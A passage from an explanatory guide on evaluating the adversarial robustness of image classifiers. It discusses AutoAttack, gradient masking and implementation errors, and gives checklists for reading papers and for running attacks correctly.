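AutoAttack remains the usual standard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust models. RobustBench flags a result as potentially flawed if Square Attack does better than the gradient-based attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports AutoAttack results at several values of ε on 1,024 images per model, which gives a curve as well as a single figure.

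Even with a standard tool available, robustness evaluations are still particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). A literature review in *Auto-ART* (2026) describes reliable evaluation as contested. It cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can produce misleading gradients with certain batch sizes and learning rates. It also covers defences that use a diffusion model to clean each image before classifying it. These looked more robust than they were because researchers had used flawed gradients and tried the random cleaning process only once per image.

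An attack can also look stronger than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* documents code that allowed pixel changes of up to 160/255, more than enough to turn any image grey, when the stated limit was 8/255. With the limit enforced, the defence kept some of its robustness. A quick measurement of the largest change in the returned images would have revealed the error.

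### Checklist for readers of a paper

- Does the paper give the library version, norm, ε, pixel scale, α, number of steps, starting point, restarts and loss?
- Do these settings match the published code?
- Which images does the success rate count, and how accurate is the model without an attack?
- Did the attack run on the complete defended model, or did the researchers only transfer examples from another model?
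- Does success rise with ε and reach 100% at a large enough budget?
- Does PGD beat FGSM, and do gradient-based attacks beat gradient-free ones?
- Did the researchers try more steps, other step sizes, a second loss and restarts?
- Do they report AutoAttack and, for an unusual defence, an attack designed for it?
- Do they combine attacks by taking the best result for each image, or only report an average?
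- How much does the result vary between runs?

### Checklist for people running an attack

1. Write down every setting, including the defaults, and save the code with the library's version number.
2. Run the attack with ε = 0 and confirm that accuracy equals the model's ordinary accuracy.
3. On ten images, check that the gradient isn't zero and that the loss changes by less than 10% at nearby points.
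4. On the same images, run the attack with ε = 1 and a long enough step. It should fool the model every time.
5. Run the full attack, keep the best iterate for each image, and check that every change is within the budget.
6. Increase the number of steps and vary α until the result moves no more than it does between random seeds.
7. Repeat with a second loss and with restarts, and count an image as fooled if any run succeeds.
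8. Run the same attack from a second library on the same images, and investigate any disagreement that rounding or random starts can't explain.
9. Run AutoAttack, and look at the four attacks separately. If Square Attack is the strongest, examine the gradients.
10. If the model contains anything beyond an ordinary network, design an attack for that part.
11. Publish the success or failure for each image along with the total.
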